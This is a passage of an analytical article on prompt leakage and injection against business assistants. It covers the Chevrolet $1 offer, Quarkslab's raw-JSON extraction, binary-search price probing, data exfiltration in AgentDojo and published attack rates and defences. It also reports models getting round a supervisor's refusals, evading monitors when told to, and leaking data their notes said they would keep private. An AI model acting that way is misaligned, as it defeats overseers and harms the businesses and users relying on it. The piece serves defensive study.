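*Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach* (Sternak, Runje and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a prompt protects secret discounts. In this laboratory demonstration, an assistant for an invented carmaker called Bord had a system prompt containing confidential regional discounts for Europe and Croatia. The researchers wrote a second version that replaced these regions with the USA and Texas. An attacking model that knew both versions then questioned an assistant and tried to work out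 which version the assistant was using. The attacker could answer that it didn't know.

The researchers ran this 40 times with each version and calculated what cryptographers call the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{answers "original"} \mid \text{original prompt}] - \Pr[\text{answers "original"} \mid \text{altered prompt}].$$

The advantage is 1 if the attacker always recognised the original and never mistook the altered version for it, and 0 if it called both versions the original equally often, which means the replies didn't help it tell them apart.

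| Protection | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Hardened prompt | 0.225 |
| Hardened prompt, and a second model screening the replies | 0.1 |

Without protection, the assistant could leak the secret when asked an ordinary question. For example, when the attacker asked whether some customers could get the price lowered to 50 per cent, it replied that customers in Croatia could. With the hardened prompt, it still revealed confidential data in around 30 per cent of attacks.

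The screening model may have helped, but the fall from 0.225 to 0.1 is a net difference of five conversations in 40, too few to show how much. Every model in the test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer assistant might hide the discounts better, and a more capable attacker might find them more often, so the 0.1 rate may not hold for other models.

The definition also sets a standard that a working price rule can't meet. Sternak and colleagues count a system as secure if an attacker can hardly tell the real prompt from the altered one. But if Bord gives Croatian customers a bigger discount, somebody can discover this by asking for a price as a Croatian customer and again as a German one. A company can hide the wording of a price rule, but buyers can still learn about the rule from its prices.

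### Ten truthful answers

Suppose an American customer wants a gearbox from Tarnfield and knows from earlier deals that the minimum price lies between $8,000 and $12,000. The assistant never states the minimum, but it truthfully answers whether Tarnfield could accept a given price.

The buyer starts in the middle and asks about $10,000. A "yes" means that the minimum is $10,000 or less, and a "no" means that it is more, so either answer removes half of the range. If the true minimum is $9,340, the assistant answers yes to $10,000, no to $9,000, yes to $9,500 and no to $9,250. The buyer now knows that the minimum is between $9,250 and $9,500. After $n$ answers, the width of the remaining range is

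$$\frac{12{,}000-8{,}000}{2^n},$$

which after ten answers is $3.91. The buyer can then offer about $9,344 and be confident that Tarnfield will accept.

The assistant has broken no rule, because it hasn't stated the minimum or sold below it. An injection filter has nothing to catch, because the assistant is meant to take questions about prices. Even withholding the minimum from the model may not help. Suppose the model passes each proposed price to a rules engine, ordinary software that applies the company's pricing rules. If the engine returns "accept" or "reject", the buyer gets the same ten answers.

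The engine therefore has to set a price without considering what the buyer proposes. A fixed offer does this by calculating one price from the product, the quantity and the customer's contract. A buyer who asks ten times gets the same price each time, and learns only that the minimum is no higher. But Tarnfield loses the sale if that price is too high for a buyer who would have paid $9,500.

If Tarnfield wants its assistant to haggle, it can set an automatic limit well above the real minimum. The engine might accept anything from $10,500 up and pass every lower offer to a salesperson. A patient buyer will find the $10,500 limit in the same way, but can't use the assistant to find the real minimum. Regular customers will probably learn the $10,500 figure and offer exactly that.

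Limiting the number of attempts also works, since three answers would leave a range of $500. But the software has to count attempts by customer and product, because a buyer can reset a per-chat limit by opening a new chat. Buyers may also share what they learn. Fortune (2024) reported on Nibble, a haggling bot for online shops, and quoted a sceptic who expected people to share guides on how to get the best price.

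The assistant can also treat every proposed price as a firm offer. A buyer who proposes $10,000 and gets a "yes" has then bought the gearbox for $660 more than necessary. To find the minimum without overshooting, the buyer would have to start at $8,000 and go up in small steps. In steps of $4, reaching $9,340 takes 336 offers, so even a generous limit on attempts would stop the search long before then.

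All these calculations assume that the model reveals only the answer itself, but models also give hints. *MAGPIE* (2025) is a laboratory test in which agents with private information negotiate with one another. When the agents had no explicit list of what to keep private, GPT-4 leaked private items in full 11.0 per cent of the time and partly, for example through hints, 48.8 per cent of the time. A remark such as "we're nearly there" could save Tarnfield's buyer several questions.

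A model's actions can reveal as much as its words. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user and know something private about that user. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the information, but it gave the information away in 784 of them (57 per cent). One agent noted that it would not tell a new website which subscription its user had, then opened the help guide for that subscription. A quoting assistant could similarly reveal the minimum by fetching a manager only when an offer is just below it. Neither experiment involved a company's quoting assistant, so the percentages don't apply to one, but the results are a good reason to keep the minimum out of the model's input even when the rules engine is well designed.

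### When the assistant agrees to a price

The best-known case of an assistant conceding a price happened in 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* recounts how Chris White, a software engineer, noticed that the dealership's website chatbot ran on ChatGPT and got it to write computer code. Screenshots spread, and other people joined in. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, one of them told the bot to call each reply a legally binding offer, then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the bot agreed. The Decoder reports that others got cheap offers by claiming to be the dealership's manager.

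This was direct injection on a live product, though the people doing it were mostly joking. The bot could write that it had a deal but had no way to sell a car. The dealership didn't honour the offer and took the bot offline. Futurism also reports that the bot's supplier, Fullpath, said no confidential dealership data had leaked.

If an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 by the owner of a small British business is accurate, a customer talked the business's website chatbot into a discount and then tried to use it on a real order. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that the discount began at 25 per cent and rose to 80 per cent, on goods worth £8,000. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that the persuasion took about an hour and that the chatbot, which had no authority to give discounts, made up a discount code.

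The shop's checkout rejected the code. The customer then paid a deposit on the order and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. Because the checkout had rejected the code, the owner could refuse the order before losing any goods. But the checkout had no control over what the chatbot wrote, and the customer could point to an offer from the company's own website. Whether such an offer binds the company is a separate legal question.

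An assistant can also concede a price when nobody is trying to trick it. In June 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reported that a BMW dealer had withdrawn its chatbot's offer for a customer's car. According to The Drive, the dealer said that after a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot mistook the 27,162.79 Canadian dollars the customer still owed on the car for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

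The assistant at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, also made pricing errors. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that a language model doesn't have current prices unless the operator connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce outdated prices.

These cases are too few to show how often assistants concede prices, and only the Chevrolet case clearly involved injection. But the same design could have prevented all of them. Tarnfield could have the rules engine calculate each price and insert it into the reply, and have other software hold back any reply in which the model itself wrote a sum of money. This would catch "$1", though it might miss "half the list price" or a promise to match a competitor. The check protects only against promises. A model that can edit prices directly, as in Tenable's $0 trip, also needs tighter write permissions.

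### Quarkslab asked for a different format

Support assistants deal less with prices, but they often have access to information about how a company works. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer support assistant at the request of the company that was building it. The assistant was a pre-production version that wasn't yet serving the public.

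Quarkslab made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant in some way to talk about itself, and all of them failed. The testers hid these questions inside legitimate ones, disguised them, and supplied fake records of the assistant's internal workings, but the assistant refused or leaked nothing. The testers then asked for a particular output format instead of information. The first such attempt also failed, but attempt 131 got something back.

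When a customer asks an insurer's assistant about a claim, a tool returns the claim as JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. The model normally turns the relevant parts into a sentence or two. If the customer asks for the raw JSON, the model may copy out the data it received, including fields meant only for other software. A rule against discussing the assistant doesn't clearly cover this, because the customer is still asking about a claim.

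Quarkslab used requests of this kind to obtain the names of the agents that handled different topics and of the component that chose between them. It also obtained the tool calls with their arguments, the results of the classifier that screened messages for safety, and internal procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt. Once the method worked, Quarkslab used a small script to collect the knowledge base one subject at a time.

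Models sometimes invent convincing technical details, so a single reply that seems to leak such details is weak evidence that they are real. Quarkslab repeated its promising messages in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, which makes it much less likely that the model invented what it revealed.

To protect its client, Quarkslab published a mock-up instead of the original conversations. It built an assistant for a fictional health insurer, MediFail Health, with five agents, four tools and four invented staff procedures. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, because Quarkslab didn't know which model its client used. El Yadini notes that the mock-up is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeded.

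This assistant would have passed a security test that only tried to extract its system prompt, but the staff procedures were probably worth more to a fraudster than the prompt. An attacker could also use the classifier's results to reword a message until the classifier no longer flagged it.

El Yadini recommends filtering the output and calls this the only fix that holds. That makes sense for tool calls and classifier results, which software can recognise by their structure and no customer needs to see. It is less convincing for the staff procedures, because the model could paraphrase them and a filter would have to recognise the meaning. The company could prevent that leak by keeping staff procedures out of the document index that the customer assistant searches.

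Filtering also has to cover every place where the model can write. The security company Praetorian tested an assistant that helped with administrative tasks such as adding users. Its developers had restricted its chat replies to fixed templates, but the model still filled in form fields, and Praetorian got it to put the system prompt there.

### How many applications leak their system prompts?

Quarkslab's client was unusually good at keeping its system prompt private. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 1,200 live applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. The researchers took attack messages from open security communities and sent each one to every application ten times.

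The researchers usually had no original prompt to compare with the replies. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise they counted a leak only if consistent content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers independently agreed. By this standard, 1,064 of the applications (89 per cent) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81 to 93.5 per cent across platforms.

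About 52 per cent of the leaking applications, or about 553, had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it. The instruction failed in at least 80 per cent of the applications that used it, even if all 136 applications that didn't leak also had one. We can't tell from these figures whether such instructions help, because nobody could read the prompts that stayed hidden to see how many contained one.

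Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in three small open models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. In successful attacks, the models gave relatively little attention to the protective instruction and more to the attacker's message, even at the first token of the reply. This is a correlation in small models, so it may not explain why the commercial applications leaked.

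What the prompts contained matters more to a business than how many leaked. All of them revealed the application's task and operating rules, but few contained anything more sensitive:

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Content from a private knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as keys to paid services | 1.6% |
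| Sensitive internal instructions, such as rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The access secrets are the most serious, and 1.6 per cent is about 17 applications. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. These applications came from public app stores. A company's support assistant could hold more sensitive material, or its developers could be more careful. However, most of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from website chatbots also held little worth hiding.

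All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four gave no formal rating. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues don't fit well in a bug bounty programme because they are not individual bugs that someone can fix directly.

Newer research suggests that system prompts are becoming harder to extract in some applications, though attackers are adapting. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* that an older attack recovered less when prompts were longer and more structured, and when the application showed only its final output. They then built a new attack that first recovers an outline of the prompt and then fills in one part at a time, using each recovered part to make the next request more convincing. It outperformed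 earlier methods on GPT-4o and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. *Just Ask* describes an automated agent that finds its own ways of extracting prompts, and Promptfoo's summary of the work reports that the agent succeeded on all 41 models tested.

Success rates like these depend on what counts as recovering a prompt. Li and colleagues show that common similarity scores can mislead. In their example, the real prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false copy that tells the agent to refuse this task scores far higher than a rough paraphrase with the right meaning, because it shares more words with the original.

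### Should a system prompt count as a secret?

Both Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe the system prompt as important intellectual property, since a competitor who has it can copy much of what an application does. A leaked prompt can also help with further attacks. Li and colleagues measured how much a recovered prompt raised the success rate of later attacks such as prompt injection. On this measure, their method beat earlier ones by an average of 6.0 per cent on chatbots and 30.5 per cent on agents. Cobalt's *LLM System Prompt Leakage* notes that OWASP added such leaks to its list of top risks for 2025.

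The security company SRLabs gives another reason to hide system prompts: they often contain assumptions about security, such as a rule never to output raw database entries. An attacker who reads that rule learns that the model can probably get raw entries and that the prompt may be all that protects them. But this is a stronger argument for moving the rule into software than for hiding it. If the database returns only the current customer's rows, Tarnfield could publish the rule "show customers only their own orders" without harm.

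Keeping the prompt secret can also make replies worse. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences on their three small models, scoring leakage and the quality of ordinary replies from 1 to 10. Defences that added text to the prompt kept quality at 6 or above, but leakage stayed between 5 and 7. Two methods that replaced the readable prompt with learned numbers cut leakage to below 2, but quality fell to between 4 and 5.4. The researchers' own defence gave similar protection with better replies. An operator would still have to weigh any loss of quality against the value of what the prompt contains.

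A company can reasonably keep its prompt private, as it might a sales script, but it should write the prompt assuming that customers will eventually read it. Keys belong in the server code that calls the outside service, since they never need to be in the prompt. Tarnfield can move the 20 per cent margin rule into its rules engine and tell the model only to quote the price that the engine returns. The prompt would then mostly contain instructions about tone and which questions to answer.

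This doesn't help a business whose main product is a carefully written prompt, because the model has to read the prompt to do the work. Some support rules have the same problem. If Tarnfield lets its assistant offer up to €50 for a late delivery, the model needs to judge which complaints deserve it, and customers can discover the amount by comparing what they received. Tarnfield can enforce the €50 limit in software, but it should choose an amount it could afford to pay every customer who learns to ask.

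## How often do the attacks work, and how far do filters and training reduce them?

The number of undeserved €50 credits Tarnfield would pay out depends on how often customers can talk the assistant into granting one. Published success rates for prompt injection run from zero to over 90 per cent. Some of that spread is due to differences between models, but a lot is due to differences between tests.

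### One model, four success rates

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded the GPT-6 models, varied widely across four tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the first two in the table below, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the others. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published with the model.

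| Test | What the attacker did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injection | An automated attacker wrote as the user | 0.05% of attacks |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | An automated attacker hid instructions in content the agent processed | 3.77% of attacks |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Testers replayed attacks selected from public contests | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI, message board | OpenAI left improper instructions on a simulated board that the agent could find while browsing | 52% of the time |

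OpenAI's injection tests used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to break other models, while the contest attacks came from people competing for prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, picked 1,810 of the contest attacks. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to draw out bad behaviour, so a high rate there is expected.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In the Gray Swan test, a scenario counts as broken if any of 15 attempts works. Even with the same number of attempts, the rate depends on which attacks the testers choose. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 put the same model's rate within 15 attempts at 20 per cent, not 27.

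Reported success rates also depend on what the test counts as a success and whether the model had real tools. A model that writes "I've refunded you" fails a test that grades its words, even though no money has moved. The direct figure is more relevant for a chatbot that only reads what customers type, but the indirect figure also matters once the chatbot reads tickets, forms or e-mails. TechRepublic points out that neither figure is the probability of a breach in production. That probability also depends on how many people attack and what the assistant can reach.

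### A hundred attempts to get an undeserved concession

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) ran a laboratory test much closer to Tarnfield's problem. Five models played support agents in ten kinds of customer service, and 100 scripted customers tried to talk them into refunds, rebookings and other concessions that company policy didn't allow. Earlier tests of customer-relationship agents, such as CRMArena, had mainly measured whether the agents could do the job.

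Each model received a system prompt and one customer message, and wrote one reply. Two language models then graded the reply from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 from a grader counted as a successful attack. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. Attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek v3.2. The other four models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang sorted the scripts into five families of techniques, and payload splitting worked most consistently. The attacker breaks an instruction into pieces that each look harmless, then gets the model to combine them and act on the result. A filter that checks each piece separately is likely to miss the attack.

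The rankings are uncertain. The 100 scripts cover ten domains, an average of only ten each, so the airline result may depend heavily on the wording of a few scripts. The graders, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the tested models, so they graded their own replies. Zhang measured how closely the two graders agreed, but this can't reveal a mistake that both of them make.

It is also unclear whether the test overstates or understates the danger. Zhang scored only the first reply, and a real customer can argue with a refusal. But the models had no tools, so a "success" was only a promise, which a real company's refund system might still have rejected. All five models are now at least a year old, so I wouldn't use the rankings to choose one. The scripts are more useful because Zhang released them with the grading code, and an operator can run them against its own assistant.

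### What a banking agent gave away

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) gave six models simulated tools in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test environment in which an agent carries out tasks such as handling payments. In data the agent would read, they planted an instruction to e-mail the account holder's details to an outsider. They tested each model with 16 tasks and four versions of the instruction.

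On average, the attack worked about 20 per cent of the time on most models and 40 per cent on Llama 4, but success varied widely with the kind of data requested. When the attacker requested only the password, the attack failed every time on every model except Llama 4, but requests for only other data, such as the balance and address, succeeded 93 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When an attack asked for the password along with other data, the agent often refused to send the password but sent the other data, such as the balance. Sometimes it sent the password too. With one other item in the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2. With two other items, four of the six models leaked it at least once, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. With so few tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from three leaks to none may be due to chance.

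The researchers think that safety training had made the models less likely to reveal passwords. If so, the training would do less to protect Tarnfield's confidential prices. A model can recognise a password in any company's data, but it can't identify "€31" as confidential unless it is told.

In a larger set of 48 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 15 per cent of the time on average. They succeeded most often when the legitimate task involved extracting data or authorising something, as much of customer service does, because the planted instruction then resembled the work the agent was already doing. The attacks also reduced most models' success at their legitimate tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points.

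These are old models too, and the most effective wording in AgentDojo addresses the model by name and claims to come from a named user, details an outsider might not know. Still, the attacks were simple and well known, and they needed no technical skill.

### Figures for the 2026 models

Developers now publish much lower attack success rates. The table lists their figures in order of release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card. The figures for GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), and OpenAI's system card is the source for GPT-6 Astra.

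| Model | Test | Success rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding in a constrained environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's direct injections | 0.01% of attacks |
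| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect injections | 0.21% of attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan's contest attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's direct injections | 0.01% of attacks |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% of attacks |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 differ only in the setting, not the model, so an operator can't assume that a figure from one kind of work applies to another. Most of these tests cover coding, browsing or operating a computer, and none includes a customer asking about a rival's prices. Gray Swan's scenarios are probably the most relevant, because they include ordinary tool use and attacker goals such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

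Operators also can't assume that one model's attack success rate applies to another model in the same family. If OpenAI ran the same indirect prompt injection test on both models, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra.

Attack success rates are clearly falling. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but it also found the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Models change faster than anyone can study them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.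 An operator therefore needs the figures for the exact version it runs, and needs to check them again after each upgrade.

PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark tests attacks on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has an interest in making this claim, but if the claim is right, other testers had missed a weakness in the model.

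Public contests provide a check that no developer controls. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8 per cent of them worked. The rate per model ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so 2.8 per cent isn't a rate for injection alone.

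Skill also varied widely among the contest's participants. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke a model, but those who did averaged 133 breaks each. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how one of these people would fare against Tarnfield's assistant.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Most of this improvement probably comes from training. Developers train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system prompt outranks the customer's messages and text from tools ranks below both. They create conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, then reward the model for replies that follow the higher-ranked text. After enough examples, the model tends to do the same in conversations it wasn't trained on.

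Examples written by people soon run out, so OpenAI uses adversarial training. GPT-Red earns a reward when one of its attacks succeeds, and the model under training learns from those attacks to resist similar ones. OpenAI also has to reward the model for finishing legitimate tasks, because otherwise it could resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads, including information it needs, such as a delivery address.

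Alizadeh and colleagues summarise three other kinds of training. StruQ sends instructions and data through separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. Its developers got the attack success rate below 2 per cent. SecAlign shows the model pairs of replies, one that obeys an injected instruction and one that doesn't, and trains it to prefer the second. Jatmo trains a model for a single task, so it has little tendency to do anything else. This cut the success rate of direct injection from 87 per cent to under 0.5 per cent, but it wouldn't suit an assistant that has to handle whatever customers ask.

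Training against one attacker's methods may not carry over to another's. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own indirect injection test and by a factor of three on Gray Swan's attacks. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts, but the gap is what one would expect if the model had learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than others. OpenAI guarded against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

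Training a model to rank instructions by their source also depends on the operator's software labeling each text correctly. Kaya and colleagues studied website plugins that passed customers' reviews to the model as system text. In those plugins, a model that ranked its instructions well was more likely to obey a review. Training against injection also can't help when the request breaks no instruction.

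Models can mishandle data even without an outsider's instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic workplace software, on tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Astra exposed data improperly in 4.3 per cent of cases, compared with 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models when to ask for the user's approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8 per cent but left Astra's almost unchanged at 4.5 per cent.

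### Filters before and after the model

An operator can't retrain a commercial model but can put filters around it. An input filter checks each message before it reaches the model. The simplest kind looks for known attack phrases. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary messages, estimates how likely a message is to be an attack and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold.

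A classifier's threshold is hard to set when attacks are rare. Suppose Tarnfield receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of which are attacks, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest messages. It will flag nine or ten attacks and about 100 honest messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are honest. Tarnfield could raise the threshold to block fewer honest messages, but more attacks would get through.

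An output filter checks the model's reply before the customer sees it. Because it checks only the reply, it doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found output filtering far more effective than any other defense they tested.

The researchers put three secrets in their test assistant's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access code and an escalation code. An attacking model sent the assistant ten messages per round, scored the replies, and rewrote the five best messages for the next round. It also tried new approaches when it stopped making progress. The assistant and the attacking model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. Replies were scored out of 1, with each secret counting for 0.3. The researchers considered a defence broken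 when a reply scored at least 0.9, which in practice meant that it revealed nearly everything.

| Defence | When it broke |
|---|---|
| Input filter (known phrases and a classifying model) | Round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing credentials | Round 49 |
| Markers around the customer's text | Round 84 |
| A stated priority for each text | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
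| All of the above together | Not within 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | Not within 500 rounds |
| Everything, including the output filter | Not within 500 rounds |

The "stated priority" was only a sentence in the prompt that ranked the system prompt above the customer's text. It is different from the training that developers do.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but I would count one combination in their tests as having held. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted anything, and those got only scraps of the prompt or the bot's name. The worst reply scored 0.1, and a single secret would have scored 0.3, so no secret leaked.

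The output filter's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. The filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the system prompt word for word, and the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the secrets and for runs of words from the same prompt. The researchers are right that a message can't change how a text search works, but it might get the model to disguise a secret, for example by encoding it or writing it in another alphabet. The filter would have missed such a reply, and the scoring would not have counted it as a leak.

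The paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each but gives the total as 15,000 instead of 30,000. The smaller number may be the count for each of the two configurations. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends the company's product for verifying defences.

A filter of this kind works best for a fixed secret, such as an access key, which shouldn't be in the prompt anyway. Tarnfield's secrets are harder to recognise. The €31 that Ashby pays for a seal could also be the price Brandt pays for a gasket, so a filter that blocked every "31" would block legitimate quotes. To avoid that, the filter would need data on which price belongs to which customer, and software with that data could have kept Ashby's price from the model in the first place.

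In the banking study, Alizadeh and colleagues tested four defences on GPT-4o. The first put markers around text from tools. The second, called prompt sandwiching, repeated the user's request after each tool call. The third was a classifier that stopped the agent if it detected an injection. The fourth limited the model to the tools its task required, so that an agent checking a balance, for example, couldn't e-mail it to anyone. Some of these defences cut the attacks' success rate to zero on the 16 original tasks, but none did on the larger set of 48. All except the classifier also made the agent worse at its legitimate tasks.

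### A second model as supervisor

Some operators use a second model to check the first model's proposed actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review does this for certain commands before they run. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, Auto-review blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

Unlike a list of forbidden words, a supervisor model can assess meaning. It could flag an e-mail with fifty customers' addresses as unrelated to a question about one order. But because it is also a language model, an attacker can write instructions for it in any text it is given. If it is given only the proposed action, it may lack the context to tell a proper refund from an improper one.

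The first model may also try to get around a refusal. When OpenAI tested how models react to a refusal from Auto-review, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured setup.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. OpenAI describes this monitoring as an extra layer and relies mainly on the model's training. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. An injection could contain the same instruction, though I know of no case where this has worked.

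### Attackers who change their approach

Many defences look effective because testers use a fixed list of attacks. Once a list is public, developers can train against it or write filters for it, and the score then shows only that those attacks no longer work. An adaptive attacker sees what the defence blocks and tries something else. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that such attackers could easily get past published defences whose reported attack success rates were zero.

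In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had fully broken only the undefended assistant after 25 rounds. It had got nothing past the output filter and only partial leaks from the other defences, so an operator who stopped testing there might have been fairly satisfied with any of the defences. In the later failures, scores stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds before a single round produced nearly everything, without the warning that a gradual rise would have given the operator.

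Newer models with their normal safety settings also leaked secrets when the prompt contained no defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst reply, which contained all three secrets. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because its attacks were weaker rather than because its defence was stronger.

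A result of zero has a statistical limit as well. For independent attempts, setting the chance that all $n$ fail, $(1-p)^n$, to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

All 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding test failed, but that result is still compatible with a success rate of 1.5 per cent, or about one in 67. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even that would cover only attacks like the ones in the test, and an adaptive attacker looks for different ones.

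### Is a low rate low enough?

People who accept these numbers still disagree about how to respond to them. OpenAI's practice reflects one view, that developers should train a model until attacks rarely work, then release it and monitor for the attacks that still succeed. Anthropic's point that real attackers rarely get many attempts supports this view.

Deep and colleagues would restrict any AI system that handles sensitive operations to trusted staff until the operator has verified safeguards in ordinary code. Willison also takes a strict view, calling 99 per cent a failing grade. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it.

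I think the disagreement is largely about what a single success costs. Take Tarnfield's €50 credit, and suppose 1,000 customers a month try to get one they don't deserve and 1 per cent succeed. The expected loss is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times €50 = €500.$$

Tarnfield can budget for that. If the bill rises to €2,000, somebody in accounts will probably notice, and the company can tighten the rules before it loses much. Halving the success rate halves the loss, so better training and filters are worth paying for.

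The contract-price table is different because a single successful injection could give Brandt all of it. With the same thousand attempts and the same 1 per cent success rate, a leak is almost certain, and halving the rate hardly changes this. Monitoring doesn't help much either if it only raises an alarm after the reply has gone out, because Tarnfield can't take back prices a competitor has already seen.

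The strict view has difficulties. Companies don't demand a zero error rate from their support staff, whom attackers also trick. Limiting the assistant to employees protects less than Deep and colleagues suggest, since the Agentforce attacks began with a form submitted by a stranger and an innocent question from an employee. And waiting for perfect safeguards in code won't work for some tasks, such as deciding whether a complaint about a late delivery is sincere, because they require a judgement about meaning.

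Even so, the strict view seems right to me for anything like the price table. The published success rates for attacks have fallen a lot in a year, and they may well fall further. But attacks on GPT-6 Astra, which has some of the best published results, still succeeded in 8.5 per cent of Gray Swan's scenarios within 15 attempts, and Brandt's buyer could make 15 attempts in a morning.

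## How can access control hold even when the model is deceived?

Suppose one of those 15 attempts works, and Tarnfield's model does whatever Brandt's buyer wants for the rest of the conversation. The buyer still gets only what the model can reach. David C advises designers to plan for this case, and describes the worst outcome of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If Tarnfield can accept that outcome, how often attacks succeed matters much less.

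### The design goal

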